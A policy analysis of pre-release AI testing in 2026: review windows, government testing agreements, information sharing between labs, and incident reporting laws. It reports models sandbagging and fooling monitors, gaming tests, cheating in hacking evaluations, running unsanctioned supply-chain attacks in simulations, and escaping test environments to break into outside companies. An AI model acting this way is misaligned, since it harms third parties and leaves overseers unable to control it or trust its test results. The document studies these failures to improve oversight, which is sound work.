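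A reasonable compromise is to run a short set of tests on each update and restart the review window only if the model has become much more capable or its safeguards have weakened. Testers should compare each update with the last version that had a full review. Suppose a gain of more than 5 points on a hacking benchmark triggers a new review, and the developer makes six updates that each add 4 points. The second update would trigger a review because the model would be 8 points above the last reviewed version, but if testers compared each update only with the one before, the model could gain 24 points without a review.

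Cheaper variants are usually less capable, but a low price can make up for that. If an attack has a 2% chance of working each time, an attacker who can afford 10 attempts has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A variant that is just as good at the attack and costs a tenth as much allows 100 attempts, raising the chance to about 87%. A variant should be exempt only if testers have considered how much an attacker could do with a fixed budget.

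Two products can also share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. One review of the underlying model could cover both, provided testers examined each product's safeguards separately.

### What became of the framework

On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. It wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part. Agreeing at a meeting is a weaker commitment than signing, and the White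 House has not published a list of signatories.

Even the participants may not have the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies had sent back edits on a draft but were now essentially relying on memory. Two companies could easily remember a rule differently, particularly the rule on which release the 30 days come before.

The reported window is still up to 30 days. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The numerical threshold for hacking remains classified. It isn't clear how this wider definition fits with the order, which designates models by their cyber capabilities alone.

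Open-weight models are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a developer can't withdraw published weights. It spares smaller developers the cost of a review, although Nolan found that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". In August, the administration was already considering extending the framework to open models, according to *SCOOP* (The Daily Signal, 2026).

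The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the things outsiders didn't know.

In December the administration published some firm dates for the separate accord that six companies signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These commitments don't include a hold before release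 or a deadline for the auditors to finish. Anyone who wants to copy the 30-day window therefore has only the order and press reports to work from.

### Is the window really voluntary?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Two weeks after the government put export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI did so reluctantly, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes it as saying it does not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center is a critic of Trump, but the complaint isn't confined to his opponents. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank,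 who also sees a de facto licensing regime.

This is good evidence that the government can delay a release by asking. It is weaker evidence about the framework, because the framework wasn't finished until August and Anthropic's trouble began with a jailbreak, not a refusal to submit a model for review.

The pressure in these two cases came from export controls, and the evidence that procurement creates similar pressure is weaker. In May, the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to test AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). That would have made testing compulsory for any company that wanted to sell to those governments, but the June order has no such condition. Companies do seem to see a connection. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker,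 2026) describes them as pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts. The Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" shows how badly a supplier can fare after a dispute, although the Center for American Progress links that dispute to contract negotiations.

Reputation probably matters more with officials than with customers. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and Morrison Foerster lists credibility with national security agencies as a practical advantage of taking part. A company that joins may also help choose the trusted partners. Customers can't punish a company for staying out if they don't know who has joined, so the secrecy removes most of the public pressure that a voluntary scheme normally depends on.

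The ban on mandatory licensing gives companies limited protection. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing scheme without using an existing statute or going to Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The clause applies only to its own section of the order and doesn't limit the government's other powers. Officials used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if a 30-day review lasted 45 days.

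The claim that the window is compulsory is therefore fairly convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and have seen what export controls can do. It would be less convincing if a leading American developer openly declined a review and faced no consequences. It hardly applies to open-weight developers, which are exempt, or to Chinese companies, which have little to gain from the US government's approval.

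A company in OpenAI's position bears much of the burden of a licensing system but has no published criteria, binding deadline or right of appeal. Drafters of an agreement can't remove the government's other powers, but they can make its pressure on companies easier to see. The agreement could require the reviewer to publish the start and end dates of each review, and to give written reasons whenever it asks a company to hold a model past the end date.

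## Testing the model during the window

What testers learn in a review window depends on which version of the model they get and what else the developer shows them. In most arrangements so far, the developer has decided whether the release goes ahead when testers find something bad.

### What testers receive and measure

Testers should ideally get at least two versions of a model. One should have the safeguards that customers will face, so that testers can try to break them. Another should have its safeguards removed, because refusals hide what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48% on a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out the questions Astra refused, Astra refused about a quarter of the test questions.

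Before Astra's release on 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, the pre-release model, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals on biology, and two configurations with safeguards. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. The helpful-only version could also rebuild biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, so testers measure skills like these and estimate how much those skills would help a novice. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on thresholds for some of its newest biology tests but says they are still difficult to set.

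Hacking is easier to test directly. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK institute built without deliberately planting a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). But the institute had switched off the model's hacking safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore much better evidence of what the model can do than of what a customer could do with the public version.

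Tests for loss of control check whether a model breaks rules without being asked to, and whether it could hide this from the people monitoring it. Besides access to the model, testers need to know how the developer trained it, what staff use it for and what the company's monitoring would catch. A July 2026 entry on the AI Security Institute blog describes how the UK institute has attacked the internal monitors of frontier companies to see whether the monitors work. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act against their developer's wishes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated that risk as very low but not negligible.

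For testers who are not embedded with the developer, the agreement should list what they can see, including training records, earlier test results and logs of internal use. A promise of "access to the model" probably covers none of these. Embedded evaluators should routinely see more of this material.

### The CAISI agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback through a joint taskforce. The announcement does not mention training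 records or internal use.

OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios the new versions were "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). According to The Next Web, they aren't contracts, and companies can withdraw at any time. CAISI can't demand a model, or delay or block a release. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, although some members of Congress want to change that.

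The office is also small. It has fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million and says the UK institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent body took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

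Transformer considers the UK institute a better tester than CAISI. It points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence for that view, but CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, so developers might not be free to publish what CAISI found. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the best in Washington.

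### The UK institute's tests

The UK institute also depends on companies' consent. Companies promised it early access in 2023. Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had provided that access by June 2024, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had. Later that year, the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The UK institute has since published tests of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

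Its test of GPT-6 Astra is a good example of what outsiders can add. The institute wanted to know whether Astra, when asked only to complete a hacking exercise, would attack targets outside it, because models in one of the institute's own exercises had done so on the live internet from 25 to 28 July 2026. The institute's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reports 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the worst, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as part of an attempted supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target relies on. The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, harmed nobody.

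For Astra, the institute therefore used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the outside world, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The institute turned off the classifiers that normally block such attacks to see what Astra would attempt without them. It ran the same test on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and found that Astra broke the rules more often than either (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), Constantin describes Astra inventing fake identities and slipping malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

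OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. The system card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results can be true, since Astra may behave better in ordinary coding and worse when its task is to hack something. But a reader who had only OpenAI's results would have missed the possible problem with hacking tasks, which is a strong argument for outside testing.

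It isn't clear that the UK finding changed the product. OpenAI launched Astra with stronger hacking safeguards and with monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. Both should reduce the problem, but the monitoring was based on a system OpenAI already used internally. There is better evidence of fixes where testers broke safeguards, as with the vulnerabilities that the system cards credit the institute with finding. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says in general terms that companies use the institute's findings to strengthen safeguards, though the government is describing its own programme.

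The UK institute's access was interrupted in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, after the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with the UK until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a US official who described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). An agreement that relies on a foreign tester should therefore name a substitute in case the developer's government objects.

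### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers can also test each other's models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explains that each company used the other's ordinary developer service, with some safety filters relaxed.

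The companies used simulated situations to test whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users who were wrong, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Models that reason before they answer weren't always safer.

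eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* notes that the tests looked for undesirable tendencies and weren't full threat assessments. Anthropic's researchers described the science behind such tests as "new and far from mature".

OpenAI said GPT-5, released that August, was much better on flattery and misuse, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's tests caused the improvement. The exercise shows that competitors can run useful tests on each other's models and publish unfavorable results, but not that they would do so before a launch, when a bad result could delay a rival's product and the tester would learn what the rival was about to sell.

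### After a bad finding

A developer that learns of a serious problem can fix it and have the testers check again, limit who gets the model, delay the release, or release it anyway. OpenAI did all four to some extent with Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the attacks that led the company to conclude that Astra had reached Critical, its highest danger level for hacking. When a browser opened a file that Astra had written, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI tightened internal access to the model, paused internal work that didn't meet the new safeguards and strengthened the protections for the public version. It first decided that Astra might be Critical on 7 August and released the model 27 days later.

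An outside firm reached a milder conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one set of tests the model found and exploited vulnerabilities every time, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluations may have used different targets, and OpenAI acted on the more worrying result. An agreement should require developers to do the same whenever testers disagree. Otherwise, a developer could hire several testers and rely on the most reassuring result.

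OpenAI released Astra even though the model was also found to be harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to do badly on a test without being noticed, Astra could fool even monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI justified the release by saying that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall and that the worst results came from tests in which it was told to evade monitoring. It also promised not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", unless it found new ways to show that a model was safe. This is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI made it, judged it and set the limit itself.

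In June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before the government acted against Anthropic. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the companies' lists of trusted partners will now need government approval, though a White House official said that the government doesn't approve releases.

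Formally, the developer decides under the CAISI agreements, the UK institute's agreements and Executive Order 14409. The same was true when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other. The US government overruled a developer when it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer describes that decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, but its results apparently made little difference to the decision.

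An agreement could leave the decision to the developer and still make a bad result harder to ignore. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to tell the testers in writing which of the four options it had chosen for each serious finding, and why. If it chose a fix, the same testers would check it using attacks the developer hadn't seen. If 12 of 200 attacks got through and the developer trained a classifier on those 12, running them again would show only that the classifier had learned them. OpenAI takes a similar precaution in its own jailbreak tests, where half of the attacks come from an attacking model that it kept out of training.

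### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

A short window makes it easy to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, testers have a 37% chance of never seeing it in 100 runs and a 5% chance in 300. At five hours per run, ten at a time, 300 runs take just over six days, and testers then have to read the results. Fewer runs are needed to show that a model usually succeeds at a task. A model that broke into Zero Energy 78% of the time would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs only about one time in twenty, so the UK result is strong evidence of a high success rate. The institute has also found that models look more capable when they get more computing power per attempt, so a rushed test that limits computing power can underestimate them.

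Testers can lose time for reasons outside the agreement. After its July incident (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), the UK institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most testing around 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra during the pause, and the institute published its Zero Energy results for that model on 1 December, 89 days after the release.

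Results for an early snapshot apply to the released model only if later training didn't change it much. The product can also change even when the model doesn't. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Testing Astra on questions or a single task gives only weak evidence of how an always-on agent will behave. The developer should give testers identifying details of the exact model and safeguards it plans to launch, and tell them about new uses as well as new versions.

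Some models also recognise tests or find ways round them. The UK institute found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that no model has yet got past the manual checks behind the institute's published results, but the institute worries these checks won't keep up. In an earlier experiment, an AI agent in one of the institute's sealed test environments worked out the organisation's name and a staff member's identity.

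Reading a model's written reasoning helps testers notice this, but the method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning this well could also leave out the parts testers look for. OpenAI saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew the monitoring existed.

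Badly designed tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. On a public hacking benchmark, Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using another it remembered. OpenAI therefore added a private version that includes only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Testers should do the same, and keep their newest tests from developers.

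Outsiders can't catch any of these mistakes if the results are secret. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said CAISI's internal testing was expected to continue. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking two White House officials about the order. In August a White House official gave no details of how agencies would report results from the new voluntary hacking tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

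There are good reasons to withhold a working attack or test questions, but those reasons don't justify hiding which version testers had, how long they had it, whether its safeguards were on, or whether they found a serious problem. Despite the halt on publishing, CAISI and the UK institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models at hacking.

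## Sharing risk information between companies and with governments

Frontier developers build their models in similar ways, so a flaw that testers find in one company's model may well exist in its rivals' models. The 2023 and 2024 commitments contained little more than a promise to "work toward" sharing such findings. A stronger agreement would have to specify what companies report, to whom and how quickly, who else may see the reports, and what the recipients may do with them.

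The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of findings, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a specified kind of event, often because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage, and a company that files reports well may still have nobody ready to act on the reports it receives.

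### What to report, and how fast

Suppose a company's staff discover a jailbreak that makes its chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and it also works on two rivals' public models. The rivals need the exact technique within a day or so to block it. A government needs to know that the problem exists and when the companies have fixed it, but it probably doesn't need the technique itself.

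A worrying capability in an unreleased model calls for different sharing terms. Rival developers have nothing to block yet, but they should test their own next models for the same capability. A description of the capability and the test that revealed it would usually be enough. The government may need to be warned first if it runs the computers that the model could attack. If the model has already harmed somebody, the developer should tell the victim before it tells rivals or the government.

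The Forum warns that companies will send unreliable reports if a deadline requires them to explain the root cause before they have found it. A drafter could ask for a brief notice within 72 hours of discovery, limited to what the company knows, and a full account about a month later.

The definition of a reportable event matters as much as the deadline. If it covers every odd result, serious reports get lost among thousands of others. The Forum wants mandatory reports only for serious incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem automatically creates a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum has an interest in narrow duties because it represents companies that would have to obey them. Its concern about excessive reporting is still sound, but a purely voluntary channel will miss some near misses, which are often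 the least harmful way to learn of a problem.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main agreement between companies dates from March 2025, when all the Forum's members signed it. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data that someone has poisoned to corrupt a model in training.
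- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own.

The agreement covers only severe risks to national security and public safety, not everyday harms such as biased answers. It has no separate category for incidents. A model's escape from a test would probably count under the third heading, as evidence of what the model can do on its own, but a drafter copying the agreement should add incidents explicitly.

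The Forum lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests, detecting intruders and preparing for incidents. Members may also use the information in training if the aim is to close a known safety gap. A company may therefore use a rival's jailbreak report to build a better filter, but not to make its product more competitive.

That limit is easy to apply to a jailbreak and much harder to apply to a capability. If company A reports that its unreleased model can break into a well-protected browser unaided, company B learns that this is possible and may try harder to match it. Nobody could prove that the report changed B's research plans. An agreement can reduce the problem by requiring that reports go only to named safety and security staff who don't choose what the company trains next.

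Because sharing is voluntary even for members, each company has an incentive to receive reports without sharing its own. Suppose each of six members finds one serious jailbreak a year, loses 1 point by writing it up, and gains 2 points from each jailbreak another member shares. If everyone shares, each member gets 5 × 2 − 1 = 9. A member that keeps quiet while the others share gets 10. The gain is small, but rivals may not notice for years, because they don't know what the company has found. A minimum duty to share confirmed, serious vulnerabilities would help, particularly if outside testers could see what each company had found.

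The Frontier Model Forum has published some information about how members use the agreement. Early on, it told researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. By February 2026, members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could come from either an honest researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It didn't give the number of reports or describe a particular fix, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information.

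The most specific outside account is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one against the owner's terms. The Forum's director told Congress in written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), that this work matters for safety because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the companies also lose customers to distillation, so their cooperation against it is weaker evidence that they would share a finding that embarrassed them.

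The agreement also leaves out some important companies, including xAI, which isn't a Forum member. xAI and the other signatories of the September 2026 White House accord did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Forum plans to try sharing risk information with other frontier developers, and in May it was still exploring how to share with governments. For now, many members talk to the US government through their own agreements with CAISI. A danger that all six companies know about may therefore reach officials only if one of them decides to report it.

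### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 created a separate channel for flaws in ordinary software, which AI models now find in huge numbers. It directed the Treasury, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to form a clearinghouse within 30 days. Companies would take part voluntarily. The administration announced the clearinghouse on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle.

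A company that finds a flaw submits it through VINCE, a reporting platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software then removes duplicate reports, checks that the flaw is real and ranks it by urgency. Engineers from government and industry work on fixes, and the clearinghouse notifies the organisations that need them. The clearinghouse is also meant to stop several teams from scanning the same program.

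At the launch, The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun taking in and ranking flaws. An official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said staff were still building a way to distribute the flaws without leaks. Neither account gave the number of flaws received or fixed.

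A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found experts divided. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, thought checking and routing reports could bring "real value" if the government did it well. But she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts, and without them reports could wait weeks or months. She also pointed out that a database of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for hackers, and asked the Treasury to record a baseline now so that people can later tell whether the clearinghouse helped. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather see the cybersecurity agency's staff and partnerships restored.

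The clearinghouse covers only some of the risks that an agreement between AI developers would need to address. A company can use it to report a security flaw that its model found in a web browser, but it isn't designed for reports that a model deceives its monitors or can help develop a biological weapon. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels.

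### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights or loss of control, if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

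SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could reveal problems long before anyone gets hurt, but they are confidential, and rival developers don't receive them under the law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents.

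New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act commit to sending an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen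 for other serious harm.

| Channel | What a company reports | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, if it chooses | Other members | None |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI, if it chooses | US agencies, then those who can fix the flaws | None |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk |
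| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |

These laws mostly require companies to report to governments after something serious has happened. Companies can voluntarily share information directly with rivals, including about jailbreaks and near misses that fall outside the legal definitions. An agreement that only repeated the legal duties would add little.

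### When models reached outside systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two outside companies. The companies were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to score better on a hacking evaluation. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

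Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Meta disclosed its own incident by 6 August. Anthropic disclosed another in September, bringing its total to four.

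OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic's, since Anthropic began its review in response. The evidence that it also prompted Meta's is mainly the timing, and Meta might already have been investigating. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have recognised the three intrusions before the review. Incidents this rare are hard to find by chance. If six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, a random check of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Once OpenAI had described the problem, Anthropic knew what to search for and had a reason to check every run.

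The announcement came too late, or contained too little detail, to prevent a similar incident elsewhere. Four days later, models being tested at the UK AI Security Institute began attacking targets on the live internet. Testers might have avoided this if they had received an urgent technical notice to check their network connections.

OpenAI and METR both investigated OpenAI's incident. Amodei cites METR's investigation, dated 26 August, as finding that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". On the same day, OpenAI published a report conceding that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The report came 36 days after the first announcement. A two-stage scheme, with a quick notice and then a full account about a month later, is therefore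 realistic even for a complicated case.

California's law probably didn't require most of these disclosures. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage from OpenAI's incident as minimal. A lawyer could argue that the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, but would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European definition might come closer to covering some of the incidents, but it may not cover tests on a model that the developer hasn't yet put on the EU market.

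OpenAI could have warned Anthropic and Meta privately through the Forum, and they could have searched their records just as thoroughly, but they would have been under less pressure to publish the results. An agreement should therefore require a company to warn other developers privately as soon as it understands the danger, and to publish an account once the details no longer help attackers. Before doing either, the company should tell the owners of the affected systems so that they can look for damage.

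### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The second case involves a discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't safely publish. On 5 December 2026 they issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when".

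On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The companies identified themselves three days later but did not name any algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that they would not publish their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

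Publishing the method could give attackers months to use it, which is a strong reason for this secrecy. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary patch can't fix them. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to move to different ones, such as the post-quantum standards, which the companies say don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

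In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. A good rule for an agreement would be that companies publish attack methods when nobody depends on the vulnerable system, and otherwise restrict them until most users have had time to stop using it.

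Secrecy, even when justified, makes it harder for outsiders to assess a risk. The three-agency statement found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice on the same day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, and a bank deciding how urgently to replace its systems would have the same difficulty. Outsiders also can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they don't know when the researchers found them.

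The method may also not stay secret for long. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, so a third could well do the same. The statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". The case for withholding the method gets weaker as more developers become able to find it, so an agreement should set a date for reviewing the decision to withhold it. A company could also give an independent evaluator a dated copy of its findings when it first tells the government. The evaluator could then confirm later how quickly the company reported them, and the method would not have to be made public now.

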